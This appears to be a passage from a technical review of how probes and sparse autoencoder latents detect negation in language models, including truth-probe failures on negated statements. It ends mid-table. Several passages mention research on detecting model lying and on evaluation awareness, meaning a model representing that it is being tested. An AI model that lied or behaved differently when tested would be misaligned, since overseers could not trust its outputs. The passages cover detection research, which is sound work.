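Tests of a probe should retrain it in each run. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared two ways of testing probes on simulated activations that contained no real effect, with a target of at most 5% false alarms. Resampling the test items while keeping the same trained probe gave false alarms up to 9% of the time. Shuffling the labels and retraining the probe gave them about 2% of the time.

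The baseline is also uncertain. In audits of real models, Braun subtracted a baseline from each probe result and found that the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much between random splits as the shuffled results did. Including this variation raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. Subtracting a single control score from a negation score can be misleading in the same way.

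### Comparing with an untrained network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper describes a similar test on an untrained BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the network's components still correlated with the sentiment of the reviews at p < 0.05, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

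Correcting for the number of tests removes the correlations. The probe's success is harder to correct for, because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the text. Shuffling the labels doesn't detect this, since the information is really there.

The effect could be very large for negation. Suppose each word had a fixed random vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions, and a sentence's embedding was the average of its words' vectors. In a five-word sentence containing "not", that word would contribute 0.2 along its own direction, while the other four would add random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.014. A probe along that direction would detect "not" almost perfectly and easily pass a permutation test, even if the encoder had never been trained.

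To measure what training adds, it is therefore better to apply the same procedure to an untrained network of the same design and compare the results. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, R A and Honnavar, 2026) did this for networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling was too easy a test there because it destroyed the smoothness of the physical quantities, so every smooth quantity passed. The paper instead required each result to beat 95% of a comparison set made up of untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. In one case, a probe explained 66% of the variance in a term of the equation that the network had learned, while 95% of the comparison networks stayed below 8%.

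The equivalent for text would be to compare BERT with several randomly initialised copies, and perhaps with a model trained on text with the negated sentences removed. The comparison should cover concentration as well as accuracy. In the example with random word vectors, negation is easy to decode but its direction is random, so its participation ratio would be around 256. A much lower ratio in the trained model would be evidence that training had concentrated the signal.

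### Many small sets can be enough

Karwa and Singh needed only 11 dimensions of BERT to reach 95% of the full classifier's accuracy, but this could happen even if the signal were not concentrated at all. Suppose negation shifted all 768 dimensions equally, by one standard deviation each, with independent Gaussian noise. One dimension would classify 69% of sentences correctly, and any 11 would classify 95% correctly. The ranking of the dimensions would be due to chance, and the data would contain about 70 non-overlapping sets of 11 that worked equally well.

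The dimensions of real embeddings are neither equal nor independent, but embeddings contain a lot of redundancy. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six encoders on 26 tasks. After removing a random half of the dimensions, the embeddings kept about 95% of their performance in classification and 90% in retrieval. The encoder E5-Mistral kept 90% of its retrieval performance without the last 90% of its dimensions.

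Outlier dimensions did not explain this. In five of the six encoders, removing them hurt performance no more than removing the same number of other dimensions, and in the sixth, removing them improved performance slightly. Takeshita and colleagues also removed one dimension at a time and found that many removals raised the average score. In E5-large, this was true of 430 of the 1,024 dimensions on the classification tasks, though each removal changed the score by less than 0.001. These tasks mostly depend on topic, so the results don't show that negation is equally redundant. But they make the comparison with random sets of dimensions more important, and might help explain why negation could be detected so well from 25 dimensions chosen for tense.

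Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a further problem with judging a ranking by the accuracy of its top dimensions, which they call neurons. They studied grammatical properties such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. They ranked the dimensions by the weights of a linear probe, by the accuracy of a probe that assumes Gaussian data, and by the difference of means, then tested each of the three rankings with both probes.

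In about half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer, one probe with a random or even reversed ranking of dimensions could beat the other probe with its own ranking. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good probe rather than a good ranking. The rankings still had some value, because the same probe usually did better with the top-ranked dimensions than with random ones. The top 100 dimensions of the three rankings also always had more in common than the 1.7 dimensions expected by chance.

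The model's behaviour also suggests redundancy. Antverg and Belinkov could often set 200 to 400 of the 768 dimensions to zero without changing the predicted words, and the ranking they used to choose the dimensions made little difference. Shifting dimensions towards the average for the other grammatical category was much better at changing the category of the predicted word. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions produced the right word in the wrong gender in 37% of predictions, while setting 50 to zero never did. The difference-of-means ranking was usually the best for choosing which dimensions to shift, although it was not the best for probing.

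### What real concentration would look like

Concentration is not necessarily an artefact. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) found that information about interjections was concentrated in a few neurons, while information about verbs was spread over many. A method that always produced short lists of neurons would not find this difference. De Varda and colleagues also found that, in all 12 models, linear readouts of linguistic features put more of their weight on a few coordinates in the original basis than after random rotations. As with other probe weights, some of those coordinates might only cancel noise.

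For negation, the most direct test would be to remove the top dimensions and retrain a classifier on the rest. If BERT's 11 best dimensions held all the information about negation, a classifier trained on the other 757 should do no better than chance. In the example where every dimension shifts equally, it would still be almost perfect. MPNet's 100 lowest-ranked dimensions gave an accuracy of 0.60, but this doesn't settle the question because that test left out the hundreds of dimensions in the middle of the ranking.

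The list should also be reproducible. A researcher could test this by ranking the dimensions separately on two sets of sentence pairs with no topics in common. Two random lists of 11 dimensions out of 768 would share 0.16 dimensions on average, and would share two or more only about 1% of the time, so even a modest overlap would be good evidence that the ranking had found something stable in that model. But if both sets expressed negation only with "not", the stable dimensions might simply respond to that word.

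## Does the signal track negation or the wording of the examples?

Pairs like "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful" differ in several ways. The second sentence negates the first, but it also contains the word "not", is one word longer and places "successful" one position later. Other pairs differ even more, as when "The dog barked" becomes "The dog did not bark", which adds an auxiliary and changes the form of the verb. The style may differ too, since people mostly deny things that someone might have believed. A signal that separates the affirmative sentences from the negated ones could be tracking any of these differences.

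More closely matched pairs reduce the problem but do not remove it. Zhou and colleagues' positive and negated prompts differ only by an inserted negation word, but that word changes both the prompt's tokens and its length.

Collecting more pairs does not help either, because the unwanted differences are much the same in every pair. The mean paired difference therefore tends towards a sum:

δ ≈ (effect of negation) + (effect of the word "not") + (effect of length) + (effect of style)

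Averaging over pairs cancels only the differences that vary from pair to pair. If "not" appears in every negated example and in no others, a classifier that only checked for that word would also get 100%.

### Sentences that separate the explanations

A researcher can test a signal on sentences in which negation, the word "not" and length don't all go together. The table compares each example with "The project is successful":

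| Control | Example | Denies success? | Contains "not"? | More words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negation | The project is not successful | yes | yes | yes |
| Neutral word | The project is now successful | no | no | yes |
| Different cue | The project is never successful | yes | no | yes |
| Affix | The project is unsuccessful | yes | no | no |
| "Not" without negation | The project is not only successful but cheap | no | yes | yes |
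| Double negation | It is not true that the project is not successful | no | yes | yes |
| Different scope | The project that is not cheap is successful | no | yes | yes |

The neutral word controls for length. It should add as little meaning as possible, so an intensifier such as "really" is a poor choice. Trying several neutral words is safer, because each has its own effects.

Four of the sentence types form a design in which "not" and negation vary independently. If s(…) is the average value of a signal on one type of sentence, then:

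negation effect = ½ {[s(not successful) − s(not only successful)] + [s(unsuccessful) − s(successful)]}

word effect = ½ {[s(not successful) − s(unsuccessful)] + [s(not only successful) − s(successful)]}

The ordinary pairs measure only s(not successful) − s(successful), which is the sum of the two effects. If a signal is 1 whenever "not" appears and 0 otherwise, its word effect is 1 and its negation effect is 0. A signal that is instead 1 whenever the sentence denies success has a word effect of 0 and a negation effect of 1. Both signals show the same gap of 1 on the ordinary pairs.

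In a language model that processes text from left to right, this design only works if the researcher measures the signal at a word after "not", such as "successful". The vector at "not" depends only on the words up to that point, so it is the same in "The project is not successful" and "The project is not only successful".

Double negation tests whether a signal merely counts negation cues. A signal that tracks negation should return to the level of the affirmative sentence when a second cue cancels the first. If every cue adds a fixed amount, the sentence with two cues will instead score higher than one with a single cue. Short forms such as "not unsuccessful" are less suitable for this test because they usually mean something weaker than "successful".

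The sentence in the last row of the table forms a pair with "The project that is cheap is not successful", which has the same words in a different order. A signal that tracks the scope of negation should differ between the two sentences at "successful". But "not" is also closer to "successful" in one of them, so the test has to control for distance.

A researcher can also train a probe on some cues and test it on others. A probe that relies on a list of known cue words would do no better than chance on the new cues. Affixes need their own comparison, since a signal might respond to any prefix. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) prompts language models to say whether made-up words contain negation, using stems such as "vibble" and a list of non-negative affixes such as "semi-" and "-ful".

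### Does the signal carry over to other cues?

Tariq, Cong and colleagues also used invented words in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper, to separate logic from what a model already associates with real words. "Successful", for example, has positive associations that a sparse autoencoder latent might track instead of negation. In Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, they found a small set of latents at layer 10 that are active for "no", "never", "fail" and "un-". The much smaller GPT-2 performed close to chance on their logical tasks.

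This is good evidence that the latents don't detect only one particular word. Tariq and colleagues also conclude that the latents are general semantic operators, not lexical detectors. Activity on four cues doesn't establish that, because a detector for a whole class of cue words would behave the same way. A semantic operator and a cue-word detector would respond differently to sentences with "not only", double negation or a different scope.

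Translation is a stricter test of held-out cues because even the spelling of the cue changes. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of affirmative and negated sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference in activations across 150 pairs, measured at the verb or the end of the sentence. They then added this vector to a model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model translated sentences whose verbs and adjectives did not appear in those pairs.

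Across six models, adding the English vector turned 48–100% of affirmative sentences into negated translations, depending on the model and language. Subtracting it removed negation from 77–99% of negated sentences. To count as a success, a translation also had to keep the rest of the content, be in the right language and not be repetitive. Random vectors typically had a 0% success rate. After Nguyen and colleagues set a few oversized dimensions in the Gemma models to zero, the vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.48 to 0.82.

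These results are hard to explain with a signal for the English word "not" or for sentence length. Negation adds at least one word in all four languages, which might contribute to the cosines, but a signal for one extra word would be very unlikely to turn "We want to participate" into a denial.

A detector for negation markers in any language could still produce these results. In Gemma-3-4B, Nguyen and colleagues found a single latent that is strongly active on the markers in all four languages. Adding or subtracting its direction reversed the polarity of at least 91% of translations. A latent in Llama-3.1-8B is instead active on the words in the negated context, but steering with it was less effective, especially in Vietnamese. We therefore can't tell from successful steering whether a signal represents the marker or the negated phrase.

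The negated source sentences all contained explicit markers such as "not", so the study does not show how the vector relates to words like "unsuccessful" or "failed". The closest evidence comes from 44 Chinese sentences that the models translated without a separate "not", for example with "unwilling". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning of 68% of these translations. The effect therefore does not depend on the word "not" appearing in the output, although the Chinese sources still had an explicit marker.

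Testing on new cues can also introduce a confound, because different cues tend to appear in different contexts. Tan and Blanco used a probe to predict whether the next sentence would contain negation. It was right about 58% of the time, even though they took affirmative and negated examples from the same Wikipedia articles where possible, which should have removed much of the difference in topic. A similar probe predicted whether the coming cue would be an affix, a single word or a phrase with 39.6% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

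A probe trained on ordinary sentences with "not" could do worse on sentences with "un-" partly because the two sets differ in content. Minimal pairs avoid this problem. When only natural text is available, the accuracy of a probe trained on the sentence before each example can serve as the baseline.

### Does the signal respect scope?

In the most direct test of scope, Kletz and colleagues used a parser to mark the scope of "not" in natural sentences such as "I don't know anyone here, I must leave", where the scope is the first clause. Comparing words at equal distances from "not" was important because distance affected accuracy much more than clause membership did in their comparison with other words.

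As described above, the presence of "not" was slightly easier to detect from inside its scope, but other words showed a similar advantage within their own clauses. In the larger RoBERTa, the gaps were:

| Word to detect | Advantage inside the scope or clause (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| not | 2.6 |
| big | 1.1 |
| wrote | 3.3 |
| house | 4.7 |
| often | 5.5 |

The comparison is inexact because the scope of "not" in this study excludes some parts of the clause, such as parenthetical remarks. But the adverb "often" has no negative meaning, and its gap is twice as large.

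In the test with "any" and "some", the signal should be strongest after "not" if it tracks where "any" can appear. English allows "I'm not going anywhere" but not "Anyone is not going", even though the subject is within the scope of "not". Accuracy did fall more slowly with distance after "not" than before it, but it was higher throughout the scope, including the part before "not", than outside it. Kletz and colleagues consider this only a partial match with the grammar.

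Separating scope from clause boundaries requires sentences in which the two differ. One of Kletz and colleagues' examples is "Kim did not go to the party because Bob was there". It can mean that Bob's presence kept Kim away, or that Kim went for some other reason. Both readings have the same words, distances and clause boundaries, and differ only in scope. An earlier sentence could make one reading clear, but researchers would then have to control its wording too.

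Westhelle and Moreira (2026), in *NegNLI-BR*, combined the neutral-word control with a comparison between two kinds of negation. Their Portuguese benchmark tests whether models can tell if one sentence follows from another. Negation changes the correct answer in some items but not in others. They measured how much each kind of negation, as well as neutral filler words, shifted the models' internal representations.

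Negation that changed the answer had a stable effect, distinct from the effects of irrelevant negation and filler words. Neither length nor the presence of a negation cue can easily explain this. However, negation that changes the answer may also tend to occur in different parts of the sentence, so the comparison is most convincing when the examples also match in position.

### Can more sentences of the same kind help?

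Two halves of a data set can produce almost the same direction even when that direction mostly reflects the wording they share.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, demonstrates this with evaluation awareness, a model's internal representation of being tested. Noël wrote six framings that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. Pairing them gave 36 contrasts around the same tasks, and for each contrast Noël computed a direction, the difference between the mean activations. Two directions from the same pair of framings but different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs of framings had an average cosine of only 0.3749.

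Noël also divides the variance of the directions into parts. About 27% is common to all the framings, 40% depends on the test framing and 32% on the ordinary-use framing. These shares imply a cosine of about 0.67 between two directions with the same test framing, about 0.59 between two with the same ordinary-use framing, and only about 0.27 between two that share neither. Averaging over all pairs of the 36 directions gives 0.375, which matches the measured value. This average therefore overstates how similar the directions are when the wordings are completely different.

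We have no reason to expect the same numbers for negation, because a text can announce that a test is under way in many different ways, while English has a few very common ways to negate a verb. The cosines of 0.48 to 0.82 between languages suggest that directions for explicit negation have more in common. But a high cosine between two halves of a set of "is" and "is not" sentences would be no more informative than Noël's 0.9995.

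It would be more useful to vary the wording. Suppose that a share c of a direction's squared length is common to all wordings, and the rest is specific to each wording and unrelated to the others. The expected cosine between two directions, each averaged over k different wordings, is then roughly:

c / [c + (1 − c)/k]

With c = 0.27, the cosine rises from 0.27 for one wording to 0.79 for ten. Adding thousands of sentences with that one wording would leave it at 0.27. For negation, a few sentences for each of many cues and sentence structures therefore help more than a large number of sentences that all use "is not".

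The choice of framing also affected comparisons between models. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between probe score and log model size was +0.94 with one ordinary-use framing and −0.82 with another, although the test framing stayed the same. Over all 36 combinations, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Four models are very few for a correlation, but both signs also appeared in two other model families. A claim that larger models represent negation more clearly would therefore need to hold across several wordings.

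The test set in Noël's study had a weakness similar to that of pairs with "not". A classifier that used only word counts separated the set's two classes with an AUROC of 0.993, while length alone gave 0.595. Any direction related to prompt format could score well on such a set. Noël criticizes the measurement but leaves open whether models represent being tested.

Sentence structure can make a probe's results misleading in much the same way. In *Larry Caused the Car to Stop, But the Model Didn't Notice*, Butnaru, Creanga and Dinu (2026) compared sentences like "Larry stopped the car" and "Larry caused the car to stop". The longer form usually suggests that Larry did something unusual, such as throwing an obstacle into the road. Linear probes on the encoder DeBERTa distinguished the two forms perfectly at layers 4 to 11, which seemed to show that the model represented the difference in meaning.

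Butnaru and colleagues then replaced "caused" with verbs unrelated to unusual causes, as in "The chef wanted the butter to melt". Accuracy was still 87.5–97.5%. They concluded that the probes had largely been tracking the more complex sentence structure. Some signal specific to causation may remain at layer 4, where accuracy for the individual control types was close to chance.

The equivalent for negation is to replace "not" with a neutral word such as "now". One test is to train a new probe to distinguish "is now successful" from "is successful". If it can, an extra word is enough to produce high accuracy, but the probe trained on "not" might still have used something else. A more direct test is to apply the original probe to the "now" sentences without retraining it. If it classifies them as negated, it is responding to the extra word.

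### Latents for words and latents for concepts

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoder latents that appeared to represent step-by-step reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between text with and without reasoning. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into ordinary text without reasoning.

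Between 45% and 90% of the latents became more active, counting small effects. In the main experiments, the effect was large for 23–66% of the latents. To test 248 of the remaining latents, Ma and colleagues asked the language model Gemini 3 Pro to construct text without reasoning that activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 passed. The test is demanding because repeated searches may find exceptions for any imperfect detector. It shows that none of these latents is a clean detector for reasoning, but it does not show whether many latents represent reasoning together.

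The insertion test must be changed for negation, because inserting "not" into a sentence usually does negate something, and a latent that tracks negation should respond. Inserting "wait" into a recipe, by contrast, does not turn the recipe into reasoning, even though the word often accompanies reasoning. The fair test for negation is to insert "not" where it denies nothing, as in "whether or not", and to remove it while keeping the negation, as in changing "did not succeed" to "failed".

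Ma and colleagues also offer an explanation for why sparse autoencoders might favour surface words. For an activation h and a set of perpendicular directions W, their simplified model chooses latent activities z that minimise:

|h − Wz|² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The penalty λ reduces the size of each activity by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 0.5, a word that always contributes 1 along the same direction keeps an activity of 0.75. A concept with the same total length spread equally over 100 directions contributes only 0.1 to each, so the penalty removes it completely.

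Negation fits this description fairly well because the word "not" stays the same while the meaning it produces depends on what it negates. An autoencoder may therefore assign a latent to "not" more readily than to negated meaning. But the model is a simplification, and the Llama latent that is active on words in negated contexts shows that autoencoders can also learn something other than the cue.

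Automatic labels are a weak guide to which kind of latent a researcher has found. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, uses language models to write short descriptions of them. It gives latent 12676 from layer 10 of Gemma-2-27B two labels, one reading "negation and punctuation" and the other describing common function words, such as "a", "it", "is" and "no". A researcher could reasonably include the latent in a study of negation or leave it out, depending on which label they saw.

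The labels for latent 102156 from the same layer differ more subtly. One Neuronpedia label describes negation words such as "not" and "don't", another describes explicit grammatical negation, and a third describes "not" in negative statements or denials. The labels therefore differ on whether the latent is a cue detector or a negation feature. According to its Neuronpedia label, latent 65353 responds to "no", "nothing", "none" and their equivalents in other languages, so the layer may have separate latents for different negation cues. Tariq and colleagues' latents come from the same layer but are not necessarily the same ones.

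The labels don't show how much negation a latent misses. Latent 102156 has a listed activation density of 0.016%, or about one token in 6,000. Tan and Blanco cite an estimate that about 9% of Wikipedia sentences contain negation, which is roughly one cue per 250 words if sentences average about 22 words. Negation cues would then be about 25 times as frequent as the latent's activations. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different texts and tokens are not quite the same as words. But even if the latent were active only on negation cues, it would probably miss most of them.

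*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds that automatic explanations tend to be too broad, and proposes testing them on sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the latent. For latent 102156, "whether or not the project succeeds" would be a good test, because the latent should be active at "not" if the label about negation words is right, but inactive there if the label about negative statements and denials is right.

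## Is a negation direction separate from truth?

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth value. In minimal pairs built from a list of facts, every affirmative sentence is true ("Paris is in France") and every negated one is false ("Paris is not in France"). A direction that separates the two groups could therefore represent either negation or truth. This link between negation and truth may partly explain why 25 dimensions of MPNet chosen for factuality detected negation with 89% accuracy.

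Including false affirmative statements breaks the link:

| Statement | Truth | Polarity | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −1 |

Polarity is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Association is +1 if the city is in the country and −1 if it isn't, whether or not the statement contains "not", so it equals truth times polarity. The three properties are uncorrelated across the four statements. But truth and association are equal for the affirmative statements and opposite for the negated ones.

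Association strongly influences what language models predict. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared the truth of statements about cities with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave them. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gave France the highest probability of any country.

### Truth probes and three directions

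Researchers train a truth probe like a negation probe, but with the labels "true" and "false". Marks and Tegmark used 1,496 statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", the same number of negations, and other sets about Spanish vocabulary and the sizes of numbers. They took the activation at the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. They found directions by logistic regression and the difference of means.

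A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that the activation is the sum of three parts:

h = t·g + t·a·p + a·n

Here t is the truth of the statement and a is its polarity, each either 1 or −1. The vectors g, p and n are perpendicular and represent truth, association and polarity. In affirmative statements a is 1, so:

h = t(g + p) + n

The difference between the means of the true and false statements is 2(g + p), so a probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction g + p. In negated statements a is −1, and the probe's score is:

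(g + p)·[t(g − p) − n] = t(|g|² − |p|²)

If |g| is 1 and |p| is 2, true affirmative statements score 5 and false ones −5, but true negated statements score −3 and false ones 3. The probe gets negated statements backwards whenever p is longer than g. If the two are equally long, the probe can't tell true negated statements from false ones, even though it may classify affirmative statements perfectly.

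Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem in this model, because the association parts cancel and the difference of means is 2g.

The same model tells us what a search for negation will find. If t̄ is the average truth of the affirmative sentences, the mean paired difference is:

δ = −2(t̄·g + n)

If the statements being negated are all true, t̄ is 1 and δ mixes truth and polarity equally. If half are false, t̄ is 0 and δ contains only the polarity direction. Association drops out of δ in both cases because adding "not" doesn't change it.

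How researchers create the false statement in each pair also affects methods that don't use truth labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) takes the dominant direction of the differences within true/false minimal pairs. If the false statements name the wrong country, this direction is g + p in the model above. If the two statements differ by "not" instead, the direction is a mixture of g and n. It is n alone when polarity is the stronger signal and half the affirmative statements are false.

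### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for truth without any labels. Its training data are pairs with opposite truth values, such as a statement and its negation. The probe gives each member of a pair a number between 0 and 1, q⁺ for the affirmative and q⁻ for the negated, and training minimises:

L = (1/N) Σᵢ [(1 − qᵢ⁺ − qᵢ⁻)² + min(qᵢ⁺, qᵢ⁻)²]

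The first term is small when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. Answering 0.5 every time would satisfy this term, so the second term rewards confident answers. A pair with 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25, while a pair with 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

The loss doesn't depend on which member of a pair is true. A probe that gives 0.95 to every affirmative statement and 0.05 to every negated one also has a loss of 0.0025, so a perfect negation detector can have the same loss as a perfect truth detector. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the affirmative and negated groups separately, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

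Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that normalisation wasn't enough. They trained CCS probes on LLaMA-30b, an earlier Meta model, using statements about science and companies paired with their negations. These are the results for three of its 60 layers:

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
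| 60 | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |

The probes at layers 60 and 56 had learned to detect negation. The probe at layer 52 reached a low loss some other way, but was no better than chance at detecting truth.

The type of probe may be part of the explanation. In the model with three directions, subtracting each group's mean removes n. The affirmative statements end up at g + p and −(g + p), and the negated ones at g − p and −(g − p). No linear probe can separate the affirmative statements from the negated ones, but a non-linear probe can, and the probes in the table had a hidden layer of 100 units. Marks and Tegmark used CCS to find single directions from city statements and their negations. In the two larger LLaMA-2 models, these directions classified statements about as well as the paper's supervised probes did.

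Levinstein and Herrmann also object that requiring probabilities to add up to 1 can't single out truth, because many other properties meet the same requirement. For example, the probability that a statement is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it is not also add up to 1. Better normalisation would not answer this objection.

Burns and colleagues' own results were better, with accuracy often above 80%. Most of their pairs were longer and more structured than a sentence with and without "not". GPT-J was the only model they tested of the type that most current chatbots use, and their accuracy on it was 62.1%.

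Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, try to detect when CCS has found the wrong contrast. They take a harmful claim and its safe opposite, and append "Yes" or "No" to each. Their contradiction index is:

CI = q(safe, Yes) × q(harmful, Yes) + q(safe, No) × q(harmful, No)

The index is 1 for a probe that detects only the word "Yes", because it accepts both claims, and 0 for a probe that accepts one claim and rejects the other. In one of the data sets, "not" appears in about half of both the harmful and the safe claims, so detecting "not" alone would not separate the two groups.

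A control experiment replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger of the 16 models, this changed the index by an average of 0.322, compared with 0.073 between negated and reworded pairs. The scores therefore depend on more than the presence of an extra token. However, these averages cover only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe claims fairly well, and the probe might be tracking social acceptability rather than truth.

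### Probes that invert

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested supervised probes, using small non-linear networks and statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics, nearly all of them affirmative. At the same three layers of LLaMA-30b, probes trained on the other topics classified affirmative science facts with 81–83% accuracy, but negated science facts with only 37–41%.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest, among other alternatives, that a probe may have learned "true and contains no negation". Such a probe would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time on those statements. Accuracy well below 50% fits association better. A pure association detector would be wrong on negated facts as often as it was right on affirmative ones, giving an accuracy of about 18%. The probes did better than that, so they probably picked up some truth as well.

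Adding 550 negated statements about companies and the affirmative science facts to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science facts to only 53–60%. The negations made up about 3% of the training data, so in the three-direction model a difference of means would still point along g + 0.93p, and their small effect is not surprising.

The inversion is even stronger in Singh, Goel and colleagues, in *Probing Negation in Language Models*. They probed RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BERTNOT, a version of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned to change its predictions after "not". The statements were facts such as "Germany is a member of NATO", false versions of them, and negations of both. For RoBERTa, truth probes had these accuracies:

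| Probe | Training statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 affirmative | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Linear | 1,000 negated | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Linear | 1,000 of each | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Non-linear | 7,000 of each | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Results for the other two models were similar, so the fine-tuning of BERTNOT hadn't fixed the problem. All three models nevertheless encoded the presence of "not" very clearly, since a linear probe detected it with at least 98% accuracy. (In BERTNOT, the detector was still 81% accurate after "actually" replaced "not", so there it was partly responding to something other than negation.)

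Singh and colleagues conclude that these models ignore negation when they represent whether a fact is true. They note that a linear probe could reach up to 75% accuracy by approximating the product of association and polarity, which might explain the 64%. But that shortcut gets three of the four kinds of statement right, so it should do well on one polarity and no better than chance on the other. The actual accuracies were nearly equal, which fits a weak truth direction better. If Gaussian noise is equal in all directions, the drop from 78% to 26% implies that g has about 8% of the combined squared length of g and p. A linear probe trained on both polarities should then be about 59% accurate, not far below the actual 64%.

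The non-linear probe's 85% is not good evidence that RoBERTa represents truth, because the vectors contain both association and polarity, and a non-linear probe can multiply the two itself.

### From association to truth across the layers

Language models may compute truth only after they have recalled the association. In the three-direction model, the cosine between the truth direction for affirmative statements and the one for negated statements is:

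(|g|² − |p|²) / (|g|² + |p|²)

One direction separates true from false affirmative statements, and another separates true from false negated statements. The cosine similarity between them is close to −1 when association dominates, 0 when association and truth are equally strong, and close to 1 when truth dominates. Marks and Tegmark saw roughly this sequence when they plotted LLaMA-2-13B's activations on statements about cities. The two directions were opposite at layer 6, roughly perpendicular at layer 11, and aligned by layer 15.

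Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failures on negated statements with a two-dimensional subspace. One direction, t_G (corresponding to g), tracks truth in both affirmative and negated statements, and another, t_P (corresponding to p), tracks truth with its sign reversed for negated statements. They found this structure in several models, including LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA2-13B and Gemma-7B. They report that a linear classifier built on this finding was 93.8% accurate in 52 realistic scenarios in which a model lied.

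The subspace alone doesn't show that the model has a general truth feature, because g + p and g − p span the same plane as g and p. The directions g + p and g − p would represent the truth of affirmative and of negated statements separately, and finding the plane doesn't tell us which pair the model uses.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used 1,594 affirmative statements about cities and 1,594 negated ones, with 70% of each set for training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, logistic regression probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes' AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers.

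The strengths of the two directions changed accordingly. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, t_G accounted for more than t_P, whose share was falling. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions.

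The three-direction model fits these figures quite well. If the squared lengths of g and p are in the ratio 10 to 38, and the AUROC on affirmative statements is 0.999, it predicts an AUROC of about 0.04 on negated ones. If the lengths are equal, it predicts 0.5.

The early probes were trained only on affirmative statements, so they could not have learned sentence polarity, although Poulis and colleagues describe them as mainly capturing it. They are better described as capturing association, and a negation direction from the same layers could be entirely separate from that.

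The choice of layer also affects how to read Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, who argue that failures under negation come from the language model and not from the probe. They trained four types of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. A probe generalised to a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5:

| Model | Topics with successful generalisation |
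|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, the type of probe made little difference. The probes also don't seem to have created the signal. On statements about animals, their AUROC was 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 with a copy whose weights were randomised.

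More capable models seem to have more consistent truth directions, but success here means only that g is longer than p at the layer tested. Bao and colleagues tested one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For the two 8B models, these were layers 12 and 13, about where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. A model that fails on a topic at that layer might succeed a few layers later, so the table may partly reflect how early each model completes the computation.

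### Telling polarity from truth

To show that a direction encodes polarity, a researcher needs all four kinds of statement and has to measure truth separately within each polarity. Without noise, the three pure directions would have these AUROCs:

| Direction | Detecting negation | Detecting truth, affirmative | Detecting truth, negated |
|---|---|---|---|
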